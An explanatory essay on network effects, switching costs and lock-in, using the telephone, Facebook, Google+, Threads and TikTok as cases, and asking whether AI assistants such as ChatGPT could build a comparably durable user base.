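# Network effects in consumer technology, and whether an AI assistant could build one like those of smartphones or social media

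## What network effects and lock-in are

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, becomes more useful with each new subscriber because there is one more person to call. Network effects help explain why Apple's iPhone and Facebook have kept so many of their users for well over a decade, against rich competitors. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, now has a user base on a similar scale. The research firm Sacra cites an OpenAI executive as saying that it had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November 2026. User numbers alone are not enough to tell whether ChatGPT is as hard to displace as the iPhone and Facebook have been. People may stay with a product because their friends are on it, because leaving is a chore, or because they have not yet found anything better, and a competitor can overcome some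 of these reasons far more easily than others.

ChatGPT is an AI assistant, a general-purpose product that people use by typing or speaking requests. A computer model composes the reply, which might be an explanation of a tax form or a working piece of software. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 about eight assistants: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI (from the company that owns Facebook), xAI's Grok, Perplexity, and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of these users and Gemini for 25%. An agent is an AI assistant, or part of one, that carries out tasks over time with access to a user's accounts and tools. For example, an agent can order the ingredients for a week of dinners as well as suggest the meals, and ChatGPT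 already connects to the grocery service Instacart for that purpose.

### The telephone and the bank account

Theodore Vail, the president of the telephone company AT&T, wrote in its 1908 annual report that a telephone with no connection at the other end was "one of the most useless things in the world". A bank account, by contrast, works well even for a customer who knows nobody else at the same bank, because money moves freely between banks. People still keep their accounts for years, because moving one means getting a new card and notifying their employer, their landlord and everyone who collects a regular payment.

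Telephone subscribers stay because of the other people on the network, while bank customers stay because switching takes paperwork. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) make the same distinction more generally in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics. Switching costs arise when a buyer wants a series of purchases to be compatible with each other, and network effects arise when a buyer wants to be compatible with other buyers, either to deal with them or to use the same add-on products.

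### What other users add

In a direct network effect, users benefit from other users of the same kind. A messaging app, for example, is useless to its owner until someone they know installs it too. Rohlfs (1974), in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service*, gave an early formal account and found that the same service at the same price could end up with very different numbers of subscribers. Economists therefore speak of a critical mass, the number of users above which such a product keeps growing and below which it shrinks. They call it tipping when network effects move a whole market to one product.

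A cross-side network effect occurs when two groups each attract the other. For example, a payment card is more useful to shoppers when more shops accept it, and each additional shopper who carries it gives shops a stronger reason to accept it. Shoppers benefit from one another only through the shops. Economists often call this an "indirect network effect." *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) gives the example of computers, where new buyers of a machine help existing owners by encouraging companies to write more and better software for it. A platform is a product through which outside developers or businesses reach its users, as they do through the iPhone's app store.

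Users can also help each other without any contact, through the data they generate. A navigation app measures how fast its users' phones are moving, so it can warn other drivers of a traffic jam. In a data feedback loop, more use yields more data, which improves the product, which attracts more use. A loop that works is a network effect, because each driver benefits when others use the same app. The loop works only if the extra data makes a difference that users notice and rivals can't get equally good data another way.

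For a network effect to favor one company over its rivals, their networks must also be unconnected. The telephone's network effect is as strong as ever, but it does not help any one company, because the companies connect their lines and a customer of the smallest can call everybody. *The Telephone War* (Mueller, 1989) describes a period of about thirty years in the United States when they did not. The Bell company, AT&T's predecessor, lost its patent monopoly in 1894 and faced thousands of new "independent" companies, and the two sides refused to connect with each other. From 1902 to 1910, more than half of the exchanges in American cities of over 5,000 people had a local competitor. A customer of one could not call a customer of the other, so a larger network gave a company a real advantage.

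Klemperer argues that compatibility between products tends to cancel the advantage of having more users. This matters for AI assistants because much of what they produce can be used by people who don't use the same assistant. A letter drafted with ChatGPT, for example, reads the same to a recipient who uses Claude or no assistant at all.

### What a user loses by leaving

A switching cost is what a user loses or must spend to move from one product to another, regardless of who else uses either one. Klemperer's first example is the bank account. Others are the hours spent learning a new computer program and the free flights that a frequent flyer gives up by changing airlines. The customer has made an investment that is good with only one seller and would have to make it again with the next. Such costs can be large. Farrell and Klemperer report an estimate for Finland that put the cost of changing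 banks at between zero and 11% of the average balance, though it is inferred from prices and market shares and does not account for customers who think ahead.

Lock-in is the state in which users stay with a product although a rival would suit them better if they were starting afresh. A customer who stays for ten years with the best bank in town is not locked in. Switching costs and network effects can both produce lock-in. Switching costs apply to each person separately, so a rival can win customers one at a time, for example by offering a cash bonus for opening an account. With network effects, the value of switching depends on what other users do, so every member of a group chat might prefer a different app and still not gain by moving alone. Farrell and Klemperer use the phrase "collective switching costs" for the burden that earlier users' choices place on later ones. They also note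 that lock-in is seldom absolute.

Agents may make this difference matter more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates switching costs that come from labour, which an agent could do, from those that come from coordination among people, which an agent mostly could not. An agent might fill in every form needed to move a bank account. It could not make a user's friends change their messaging app, although it could make it easier to use two apps at once. Data portability, the ability to take one's data to a rival by law or through a product feature, also reduces the paperwork of switching but does not move the user's friends.

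An assistant's memory, meaning the preferences and past conversations it stores, creates lock-in, as a bank account does. The technology analyst Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, calls memory "stickiness, not a network effect". One user's stored history would be annoying to lose, but it is of no use to other users.

Multi-homing is using, or building for, two or more competing products at once, and single-homing is keeping to one. A person with two messaging apps on one phone is multi-homing, as were many American businesses around 1905 that had both a Bell telephone and an independent one. Multi-homing weakens network effects as a barrier to new competitors, because people can join a new network without leaving the old one. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, uses multi-homing to explain why MySpace, the leading social network before Facebook, lost nearly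 everything despite its early advantage. Its members could try Facebook for free and leave MySpace later.

Multi-homing does not prove that leaving a service is easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 users of AI assistants, found that many used several, and it interpreted this as a sign of low switching costs. But adding a second bank account is easy too, and many people who have done so would still dread closing the first.

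Finally, a default is the product that a device or service uses unless the user chooses another, like the web browser on a new laptop. Defaults can hold people who could switch in a minute, because many people never get round to choosing. They do not make the product better or harder to leave, but they give a great deal of power to whoever sets them.

### Advantages that resemble network effects

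A famous brand brings in customers who have never tried the product. In Zou's survey, 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but did not use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants. For Claude, the share was 41% among people who knew of it but did not use it, and 76% among users. ChatGPT's reputation is an asset, but like a well-known bank's, it reassures people individually, and a rival can build one too.

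Habit is harder to classify, but economists generally treat it, along with brand loyalty, as a psychological switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of breakfast cereal in which households behaved as though changing brands cost them $3.43 on average, more than the price of any brand in the study. This cannot be a network effect, because a cereal is no better for one household when others eat it. The figure suggests that psychological switching costs can be substantial. The same study found that advertising could be effective at drawing away other brands' loyal customers.

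Economies of scale are the fall in a company's average cost as it produces more. They benefit the seller first and reach users only if the company lowers its price or spends the savings on a better product. They are easy to confuse with network effects, and companies have little reason to correct the mistake. When ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users in February 2026, OpenAI's announcement said, "As usage scales, the product improves in ways people feel immediately" (quoted in Malik, 2026, *ChatGPT reaches 900M weekly active users*). Its first examples were faster responses and higher reliability, which come mainly from spending on more computers and engineers. A competitor with enough money could buy these before it had any users, but no amount of spending would have made a telephone useful to its only owner.

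The history of the telephone suggests that the distinction matters. Mueller concludes that economies of scale were not decisive in creating the American telephone monopoly. At their peak, the independent companies had roughly half of the country's telephones, so they were evidently able to operate. But they could not connect customers to everyone, as the monopoly could.

A large user base is the easiest of these false signs to mistake for a network effect. Products with strong network effects do end up with many users, but popular films also draw large audiences without them. Evans points out that 80% of ChatGPT's users sent it fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of under three a day, and describes the usage as "a mile wide but an inch deep". A rival can win over users one at a time if they have no ties to one another and little invested in the product, whereas a rival to Facebook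 has to move whole circles of friends.

### Four tests of a durable user base

Smartphones and social networks each combine several of these mechanisms, and no single figure measures them all. Four questions distinguish a user base like theirs from one that is merely large.

1. Does a user gain from other users? The telephone passes this test and the bank account fails it. For an AI assistant, a pass would mean that it became more useful to a person because friends or colleagues joined it, because their use attracted outside services, or because their data improved it. The gain also has to stop at the product's edge. If users of rival assistants receive the same benefit, it holds nobody in place.

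2. Do equally good rivals fail to win users over? Quality has to be equal, or nearly so, because users who stay with the better product need no special explanation. The most informative moments are therefore those when a rival has just caught up or pulled ahead. A bank can pass this test on switching costs alone, so a pass shows that something holds the users without showing what it is.

3. Do most users rely on one product? Reliance differs from trial. In Zou's survey four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% named different main assistants for different kinds of task. By that stricter measure a small majority relied on one. Smartphones pass easily, since few people carry two. Social networks pass less clearly, because many people belong to several, although they may have only one place to find a particular set of friends. Single-homing can also reflect simple contentment,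 which is why this test means little unless equally good rivals are failing too.

4. Must outside businesses be present on it? "Must" is the important word. A company may put its service inside an AI assistant as a cheap experiment and lose nothing by withdrawing it. The test is whether absence would cost it customers. In Louisville, Kentucky, in 1910, a lawyer for the independent telephone company counted who subscribed to both of the city's networks. Only 18% of all subscribers did, but among banks, railroads and hotels the share was between 75% and 100%. They paid twice because their customers were on both. Two products can pass this test at the same time, as the iPhone and phones running Google's Android system do today: a large bank that offered an app for only one of them would be turning away a good part of its customers.

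## How a market settles on one product

A product with a network effect can succeed or fail at the same price, with the same features and potential customers, depending on how many people already have it. Rohlfs was working at Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, when he published his 1974 model. His main example was a new video calling service, whose first customer would have nobody to call.

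### Critical mass, worked through

Suppose a service is worth w × n to a person each month, where n is the share of the population that has joined, from 0 to 1, and w is how much that person wants to communicate. Let w vary evenly across the population from 0 to 1, with 1 standing for $100. Someone with a w of 0.6 would pay up to $60 a month if everyone else had the service, $30 if half did, and nothing if nobody did.

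At a price p, a person wants the service if w × n is at least p, so w has to be at least p/n. Because w varies evenly, the share of people who clear that bar is 1 − p/n. The market comes to rest when the share who want the service equals the share who have it:

n = 1 − p/n, which rearranges to p = n(1 − n).

At $16 a month, p is 0.16, and the equation has two solutions, n = 0.2 and n = 0.8. Zero is also an equilibrium, since a service with no subscribers is worth nothing to anyone. The same service at the same price could therefore end up with 80% of the population, 20%, or nobody.

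The 20% outcome would not last, though. In a town of 1,000 people, if the 250 keenest subscribe, the service is worth at least its $16 price to 360 people, so more of them join. Once 360 have it, 556 want it, then 712, then 775, and the number keeps rising toward 800. If only the 190 keenest subscribe, just 158 of them find the service worth its price. Once the others cancel, it is not worth $16 even to the keenest person in town, and everybody leaves. The critical mass is therefore 200 subscribers. The 800 level is stable from both sides. If a free trial pushed the number up to 900, it would fall to 822, then 805, and settle near 800.

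The threshold depends on the price. At $9 a month, the critical mass falls to 10% of the population and the stable outcome rises to 90%. Above $25, no number of subscribers can sustain the service, even though three quarters of the population would pay more than $25 if everyone belonged. The other quarter would leave, which would make the service worth less to those who remained, and some of them would leave in turn, until nobody was left.

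This is why a seller may sensibly lose money at the start. Rohlfs considered giving the service away to a chosen group, and warned that "half measures are worse than useless", because a group below critical mass shrinks to nothing once the free period ends. The seller can instead start with a low price and raise it as members join. In this simple model, no member has a reason to leave as long as the price rises no faster, in proportion, than the membership.

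AI assistants did not need existing users to attract new ones. ChatGPT's first user could get a letter drafted while nobody else had an account. If some people value a product above its price even when they are its only users, having no users is not an equilibrium, and the product can grow from nothing without a subsidy. ChatGPT's rapid early growth is therefore not evidence that it passed a critical mass.

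### Expectations and compatibility

Subscribers in the 1970s rented their telephones and could cancel, so Rohlfs could assume that people considered only how many others belonged to the network at the time. Someone who buys an expensive machine to keep for years has to guess how many others will buy the same one. Katz and Shapiro (1985) built their model around that guess in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*. In the model, a buyer will pay a basic amount for the product itself, plus an amount that depends on how many users they expect the network to have. Companies then choose how much to sell. Katz and Shapiro counted an outcome as possible only if buyers' guesses turned out to be right.

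When the companies' products don't work together, several outcomes pass this test, even if the companies have identical costs and equally good products. They may share the market equally, a few may survive while the others sell nothing, or all may survive with very unequal shares. A company can be large simply because buyers expected it to be. One seller can hold the whole market only if the network effect is strong compared with what people would pay for the product on its own. If it is strong enough, an equally good rival that nobody expects to have users could match the leader's offer only by selling at or below cost. Katz and Shapiro suggested, but did not test, that IBM's reputation as a market leader might explain how quickly it came to dominate personal computers in the early 1980s.

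If the products work together, a buyer of any brand benefits from the users of every brand. Only one outcome is then possible, in which the companies have equal shares and total sales are higher than under incompatibility. The leader in an unequal market could therefore lose from compatibility. Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose it, even when buyers and rivals would gain more than the leader would lose. Small companies tend to favor it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth to society. Bell's refusal to connect the independent telephone companies fits this pattern, though the independents also refused to connect.

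Whether the leader or a smaller company gets its way depends on how their products would be made compatible. The leader can veto a joint standard, but a smaller company can build an adapter without the leader's permission. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's. The leader can still try to block an adapter in court, as makers of video games were doing when Katz and Shapiro wrote.

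Their model covers a single period, so it leaves out what a small company can do over time. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) modeled rivals that compete year after year. As long as network effects are not too strong, companies that start at similar sizes choose to keep their products compatible. If one pulls ahead and makes its product incompatible, the smaller one cuts its price to narrow the gap until both prefer compatibility again. In this second model, that response can keep any company from dominating in the long run. A network effect therefore does not have to tip a market, especially one with two or three strong companies.

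### How chance can pick the winner

When several outcomes are possible, small chance events can decide which one occurs. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and nobody prefers driving on the left or the right. At first people drive on both sides, but once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else adopts it. Which side wins might depend on where somebody put the first traffic lights, or on a dog running into the road.

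He then built a model of two competing technologies, A and B. Half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each makes one permanent choice, and each technology becomes more valuable with every person who picks it. Suppose an adopter's natural favorite starts out worth $4 more than the other technology, and each existing user of a technology adds $1 to its value. Every adopter picks the natural favorite until one technology leads by five users. From then on, the lead is worth more than the $4 preference, so everyone who arrives chooses the leader. If each new adopter is equally likely to prefer A or B, the market reaches this point after 25 adopters on average, and each technology wins half the time. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one without also knowing the order of arrival.

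If extra users made no difference, the same random order of arrivals would leave A and B with about half the market each, because chance events average out in the long run. FindLaw's encyclopedia entry on path dependence, the idea that outcomes depend on the order of past events, describes this averaging as the usual expectation in economics, and Arthur's argument met resistance for that reason. The research institute IIASA, which published his working paper, reports that the work took six years and 14 rewrites. The journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that expectations can make lock-in more likely, since people also pick the technology they think others will pick.

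Two of the assumptions matter a great deal for AI assistants. The first is that the benefit of extra users keeps growing. Arthur noted that if it levels off, both technologies can survive, because a lead gives no further advantage once both have passed the point where extra users help. The second is that each adopter chooses once, which is true of railway gauges but not of free apps, since users can switch apps at any time. Schmalensee argued that much of the research after Rohlfs concerned durable choices like the railway gauge and offered little insight into services that people can freely drop.

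### When a better newcomer still fails

Suppose that the market has settled, and a better product appears. Whether it can displace the leader depends on three amounts, all in dollars a month for a typical user:

- b is the value of the incumbent's network: the friends, apps or other benefits that a user has there because other people use it, and would not find on a newcomer's empty network.
- s is the switching cost, spread over the months for which the user expects to keep the new product.
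- q is the newcomer's quality advantage, or how much more its product would be worth if both had the same network.

A user who moves alone gains q but loses s and b, so they move only if q is greater than s + b. If everyone moved together, nobody would lose b, and they would all gain as long as q was greater than s. When q is between s and s + b, users would be better off if they all moved to the newcomer's product, but none of them has a reason to go first.

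If the network benefit b is $10 a month and the switching cost s is $3, a user who expects to move alone needs a newcomer that is better by more than $13 a month. If everyone moves together, an advantage of just over $3 is enough. A newcomer that is better by $5, or even $12, can therefore fail even though every user would prefer that it had won. If b is zero, as for a product with no network effect, both thresholds are $3. Users still keep a slightly worse product out of convenience, but the gap between what is good for one user and what is good for all users disappears.

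Most people would expect some of their contacts to move and others to stay. If a network's value is proportional to the number of contacts on it, a user who expects a share m of their contacts to move will follow when q is greater than s + b(1 − 2m). The newcomer then needs this quality advantage:

| Share of contacts expected to move | With b = $10 and s = $3 | With b = $0 and s = $3 |
|---|---|---|
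| None | $13 | $3 |
| A quarter | $8 | $3 |
| Half | $3 | $3 |
| Three quarters | −$2 | $3 |
| All | −$7 | $3 |

A newcomer that is better by $5 wins over every user who expects more than 40% of their contacts to switch, and no one who expects fewer. This threshold is another form of critical mass. The negative numbers show the danger that, when enough friends are leaving, people will follow them to a worse product rather than stay behind alone.

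Economists call these two failures "excess inertia", in which a better standard does not catch on, and "excess momentum", in which people adopt a new standard too readily. Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) found that either can happen when people move gradually from one standard to another. Inertia can arise because the first people to move bear a disproportionate share of the burden, since for a while they are compatible with few others. Momentum can arise because people who move ignore the harm to users left on the old standard. The paper also found that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently. In terms of the table, the incumbent only has to hold the rival below 40% until people stop expecting the rival to win.

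*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, a 1985 paper, examines whether an industry can get stuck with a worse standard when all its members want the better one. It cannot if the members share the same preferences and know that they do, because the first to switch can be confident that the others will follow. They can get stuck only if they are unsure what the others want. This is less of a problem for a married couple than for a hundred million strangers, and it explains why an employer, who can move a whole office at once, is a valuable customer for a newcomer.

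### Keeping both products

If people can keep two products instead of having to choose one, a user adds the newcomer when its extra value exceeds the cost of keeping a second product. Neither b nor s matters, because the user gives up nothing on the old one. Suppose a new assistant does a few jobs better than the user's present one, an improvement worth $4 a month, and the clutter and attention of a second app cost the equivalent of $1 a month. The user adds the new assistant because $4 exceeds $1. If the user had to choose, $4 would be far less than the $13 needed to draw a lone user away from a strong network.

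Multi-homing greatly reduces the problem of critical mass but doesn't remove it, because a messaging app with no contacts on it has almost no extra value. People can try the new app without abandoning anybody, and each person who joins makes it worth a little more to their friends. When everyone has both apps, b falls to zero, since a user who drops the old one doesn't lose touch with anyone. The newcomer then needs an advantage of only $3 to become the sole product. MySpace's members could move to Facebook this way.

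A second product costs almost nothing if it is a free assistant, $20 a month if it is a paid assistant at that price, and several hundred dollars if it is a phone. Agents may make using a second assistant less convenient, because a user would have to give each one access to the same email, calendar and bank account, and prevent them from making duplicate bookings. Incumbents in general have a reason to make a second product awkward to keep.

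### What a larger network is worth

All of this depends on the size of b, and the best-known rule for estimating it, Metcalfe's law, probably overstates the value of large networks. The rule grew out of a slide that Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet system for connecting computers, made in about 1980 to persuade early customers. Under Metcalfe's law, the value of a network grows with the square of its number of users, because each of N people can connect to N − 1 others, which makes about N² connections in all. Doubling the membership therefore makes the network four times as valuable in total and twice as valuable to each member.

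Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006), in *Metcalfe's law is wrong*, objected that the law treats all connections as equally valuable. Most people would pay a good deal to reach their family and close colleagues, and next to nothing to reach a random stranger in another country. *Challenge to Metcalfe's Law*, a summary of the debate by the research group GroupLens, also centers the argument on the steep decline in the value of reaching additional people. If a member's second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the total for each member grows with the logarithm of N, and the network as a whole grows with N × log(N). The critics thought that much of the overvaluation of internet companies in the late 1990s came from the difference between Metcalfe's formula and "the more sober reality of n log(n)" (quoted in Converge Digest, 2006).

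The choice of formula greatly changes b, the incumbent's advantage. Suppose an incumbent has 100 million users and its network is worth $10 a month to each of them, while a newcomer has 10 million users. Under Metcalfe's law, the newcomer's network is worth $1 a month to each user, so b is $9. Under the critics' formula, it is worth $8.75, so b is only $1.25. With a switching cost of $3, a user moving alone would require a quality advantage of $12 under Metcalfe's law and $4.25 under the critics' formula.

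The squared rule also fits poorly with how companies behave. When two networks connect, both sides gain the same number of new links, however unequal their sizes. By that rule they would benefit equally, and large networks would have little reason to refuse. Under the critics' formula, when a network of one million connects with one of nine million, the smaller network's members gain about 2.4 times as much in total as the larger one's. This fits better with Katz and Shapiro's finding that the leader usually resists connecting.

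In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking*, Metcalfe defended his claim that a network's value grows with the square of its membership against what he called the latest attack on it. Zhang and colleagues (2015) later supported him in *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law*, which fits the square law to the two companies' revenue. But revenue is a weak measure of what a network is worth to its members. Facebook got better at selling advertisements in the same years that its membership grew, and fitting a curve to revenue and membership cannot separate the two effects.

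Each of the two formulas may be right for a different kind of growth. When a network spreads through a person's own town, each new member may well be a friend, and a network with twice as many of that person's friends is worth about twice as much to them. When it opens in another country, existing members gain very little. Neither formula therefore predicts what a person would lose by leaving, because that depends on how many of their own contacts are on each network.

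In 1974 Rohlfs doubted that his own simple model was realistic, because most people do much of their communicating with a few principal contacts. Suppose each person joins if three of their five closest contacts belong. Then nobody might join, everybody might join, or the outcome might be one of many in between, depending on who knows whom. A service can start much smaller if two people would each pay the price just to reach the other, because they can agree to join together. Rohlfs thought such pairs probably explained much of the telephone's early success, since telephones sold well even when each line ran privately between two places.

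A market can also settle differently in different groups. If people care only whether others in their own group use a service, each group has its own critical mass. With ten such groups and two stable outcomes for each, the whole service has up to 1,024 stable outcomes. A newcomer can win one group at a time, whatever the incumbent's total membership. Schmalensee remarked that Facebook's campus-by-campus launch could have come straight from Rohlfs's paper.

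### The dispute over inferior winners

The QWERTY keyboard is the most common example given of a market settling on a worse product. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the letters of his typewriter so that the typing bars would jam less often, which put QWERTY at the start of the top row. Remington made about 1,000 of the machines. In Arthur's account, employers then bought QWERTY because typists knew it, and typists learned it because employers had it, long after jamming had ceased to matter. The Dvorak keyboard of 1932 was reported to be 35% faster, but few people adopted it. Arthur also listed the narrow gauge of British railways and the American color television system, and suggested that steam cars might have been as good as petrol ones with equal development. IIASA adds the VHS videotape, which by its account beat Beta despite being the worse technology.

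The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined these cases and found the evidence weak. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they traced the strongest claims for Dvorak's layout to wartime tests by the US Navy, for which Dvorak had worked. In a 1956 study for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, ten typists retrained on his keyboard. They needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed, and after that they improved more slowly than typists who practiced on QWERTY. Videotape buyers may simply have preferred VHS, because an early VHS cassette held two hours, enough to record a whole film, while an early Beta cassette held only one.

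Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that early events can shape what people use later, but disputed that markets often get stuck with something worse when people could have done better. They distinguished three situations. In the first, history decides between equally good options, such as which side of the road to drive on. In the second, people choose sensibly with what they know and regret it later. In the third, people could have known that a better outcome was available, and the gain from changing would have exceeded the cost. They counted only the third as a market failure and argued that proven examples are very rare, because somebody can usually make money by organizing a change that is worth more than it costs. The owner of a new product can give it away or pay the first users, and can sell to whole groups at once.

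In terms of the displacement condition, the newcomer pays early movers to give up b. If its product is better by $5 a month and a lone user needs a $13 advantage to switch, the newcomer has to offer each early mover more than $8 a month until enough others follow, or about $100 over a year. A rich company can do this, and investors have often funded it in the 2010s and 2020s.

Paul David, the economic historian whose 1985 article made the QWERTY story famous, replied that his critics had changed the subject, because path dependence is a claim about how outcomes come about and can be true whether or not the result is wasteful. The critics' strictest category is also somewhat circular. If lock-in counts only when somebody could have corrected it at a profit, examples will be rare almost by definition, because somebody usually will have done so. Arthur argued that the comparison is unfair to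 the losing product. The petrol engine had a century of improvement and the steam car did not, so nobody can now measure how good steam cars would have become.

Railways are a stronger example than keyboards. *Path dependence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of economic history, explains that a gauge is more valuable to a railway when its neighbors use the same one. Spain built its main lines to a wider gauge than France's, and freight has had to change wagons or wheels at the border ever since. Few people would choose this if they were starting again, but relaying a country's track is enormously expensive. Liebowitz and Margolis would argue that if the cost exceeds the benefit, leaving the track alone is the right decision. A high s is a real cost, so a user who stays because of it is not necessarily making a mistake.

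The dispute is about newcomers that are clearly better than the incumbent. If a newcomer is only as good, q is zero, and any positive b or s is enough to keep people where they are, which is all a durable user base requires. The rarity of proven mistakes is therefore somewhat encouraging for a company with a much better product, but not for one whose product is only equally good. *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (1999), by Liebowitz and Margolis, compared the market shares of computer programs with their scores in magazine reviews. Lotus 1-2-3 had been the dominant spreadsheet, with millions of people exchanging its files, but it lost its lead to Microsoft's Excel after reviewers came to prefer Excel. Its decline also coincided with the move to Windows, when many users had to learn a new program anyway. Excel could open Lotus files, so people who switched could still work with colleagues who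 had not.

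## How users attract other users: social networks and AI assistants

In a social network, the network benefit b that a user gives up by moving alone comes mostly from particular people, perhaps a few dozen for each user. A small network that includes those people can therefore be worth more to the user than a huge one without them.

### Facebook and MySpace

MySpace opened in 2003 and was the leading American social network by 2005, when News Corp bought it for $580 million. Facebook began in February 2004 as a website for Harvard students. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia traces its spread to other campuses and then, in 2006, to the general public.

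At first Facebook admitted only people with an email address from a college where it had opened. More than half of Harvard's undergraduates joined within a month, and Facebook then opened at Columbia, Stanford and Yale. It had about one million members at the end of 2004, when MySpace had several times as many.

Suppose that a student keeps up with 50 people on campus, and that 60% of the campus is on Facebook and 10% on MySpace. The student would find 30 of the 50 on Facebook and five on MySpace, even if MySpace, the incumbent, had twenty times as many members in total. Facebook needed only a few thousand members to reach that position at one college, and it could then do the same at the next. By the time it admitted everybody, it had many dense groups whose members had friends, parents and coworkers outside those groups.

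According to comScore, a firm that measures web audiences, Facebook caught up with MySpace worldwide in April 2008 and in the United States in May 2009, when each had about 70 million US visitors a month. News Corp sold MySpace in 2011 for about $35 million. By the end of that year, almost 850 million people used Facebook each month, and more than 3 billion do today.

Density was probably not the only cause. MySpace's pages were slow and crowded with ads, partly because News Corp had promised Google a minimum amount of traffic in a $900 million advertising deal. Facebook therefore also had a better product, and the effects of density and quality are hard to separate.

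### Google+ and Threads

Google opened its own social network, Google+, in June 2011 with a reach few newcomers have had. It linked to Google+ from the top of its other pages and, for a time, required a Google+ account to comment on YouTube. By October 2013, the company counted 300 million monthly visitors to the Google+ feed.

In January 2012, comScore estimated that visitors spent about three minutes a month on Google+, compared with more than seven hours on Facebook. Google disclosed in 2018 that 90% of Google+ visits lasted less than five seconds, and it closed the consumer version in April 2019.

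Google+ did not meet the displacement condition, even though Google had cut the switching cost s almost to zero, since most people already had a Google account. Google+ did roughly what Facebook did, so q was small, and users' friends were on Facebook, so b was large. Google could bring a person to the site but could not bring that person's friends at the same time.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, came closer to doing that with Threads, a service for short public posts like those on Twitter. Threads opened in July 2023, and a hundred million people signed up within five days. They signed in with an Instagram account and could choose to follow everyone they followed there, including people who had not yet joined Threads, so those people already had some followers when they did join.

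Many of them soon lost interest. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that daily use on Android phones fell by about 80% within a month. But Meta kept promoting Threads posts inside Instagram, and it reported 400 million monthly users by August 2025. Threads also had an easier target than Google+ did. Elon Musk had bought Twitter in October 2022, and many of its users disliked the changes and wanted an alternative. Existing connections helped Threads start, but they might not have been enough against a rival whose users were content.

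### TikTok and the declining role of friends

TikTok does not depend on connections between friends. People spend more than 70% of their time on TikTok in the For You feed, where an algorithm picks videos by strangers based on what the viewer has watched before. A newcomer who knows nobody there gets almost the full product on the first day, without having to leave Instagram.

TikTok still needed people to make the videos, so its owner, ByteDance, acquired Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, and merged it into TikTok in August 2018. By the start of 2025, more than 170 million Americans used TikTok each month. Worldwide, it took 49 months to reach a billion users, compared with 92 for Instagram and 103 for Facebook, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

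A network that depends on strangers' videos is easier to copy than one that depends on friends. Meta added a feed of short videos called Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and YouTube added Shorts. TikTok told Australian regulators that the three were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". Creators often post the same videos on all of these apps, so no app gains much from having them.

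Competing this way also made Meta's own apps depend less on friends. Americans now spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on friends' posts. Boasberg lists several causes besides TikTok. Faster mobile data made video practical, and better algorithms could find strangers' videos that were more interesting than friends' updates. People moved their sharing into private messages and group chats. Friend lists also aged. Someone who joined Facebook in college may have a list full of people they no longer know, so b can shrink for a member while total membership grows.

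### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and two colleagues (2025) measured something close to b by offering students money to deactivate their accounts. They surveyed more than 1,000 American college students between July and September 2023. According to the 2023 working paper of the same title, each student chose repeatedly between keeping an account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for a given sum. A computer then drew a payment at random. If the draw exceeded the least that a randomly selected student would accept, the researchers would invite that student to deactivate the account for the drawn sum. A student who exaggerated could therefore miss a good offer, and one who asked for too little could end up quitting for less than the account was worth to them.

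The researchers asked about three situations. In the first, the student would quit alone. In the second, the researchers would also have asked all the other participating students at the university to quit for money. In the third, the student decided whether every participant, including themselves, would quit together. These are the average answers of current users, from the group's 2026 summary for the Brookings Institution, *Product market traps in social media*:

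| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The student quits after others have had the same request | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participants quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first two rows set rough limits on b. For TikTok, b was at most $55 over the four weeks, because the $55 includes the pleasure of watching videos, which a good rival could also provide. It was at least $16, the difference between the two rows, and probably more, because even in the second situation a student's friends elsewhere and TikTok's video makers would have stayed. For Instagram the limits are $10 and $47. With a switching cost of $3 a month, a rival would have had to be better than TikTok by at least about $19 a month to win over a typical student moving alone.

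The third row shows that much of b was the unpleasantness of being left out. The average TikTok user lost $55 of value by quitting alone but would have paid $24 for the whole campus to quit, so being the only one without TikTok was $79 worse than being on a campus where no participant had it. A user can therefore have a very large b on a network they wish did not exist. Among users who wished this, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

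Nonusers felt the effect too. The researchers found that 83% of the students who did not use TikTok would pay something for the others to stop using it. A company can profit from this by making it more noticeable when someone doesn't use its product. The working paper gives the example of Apple, which shows messages from people without iPhones in green bubbles.

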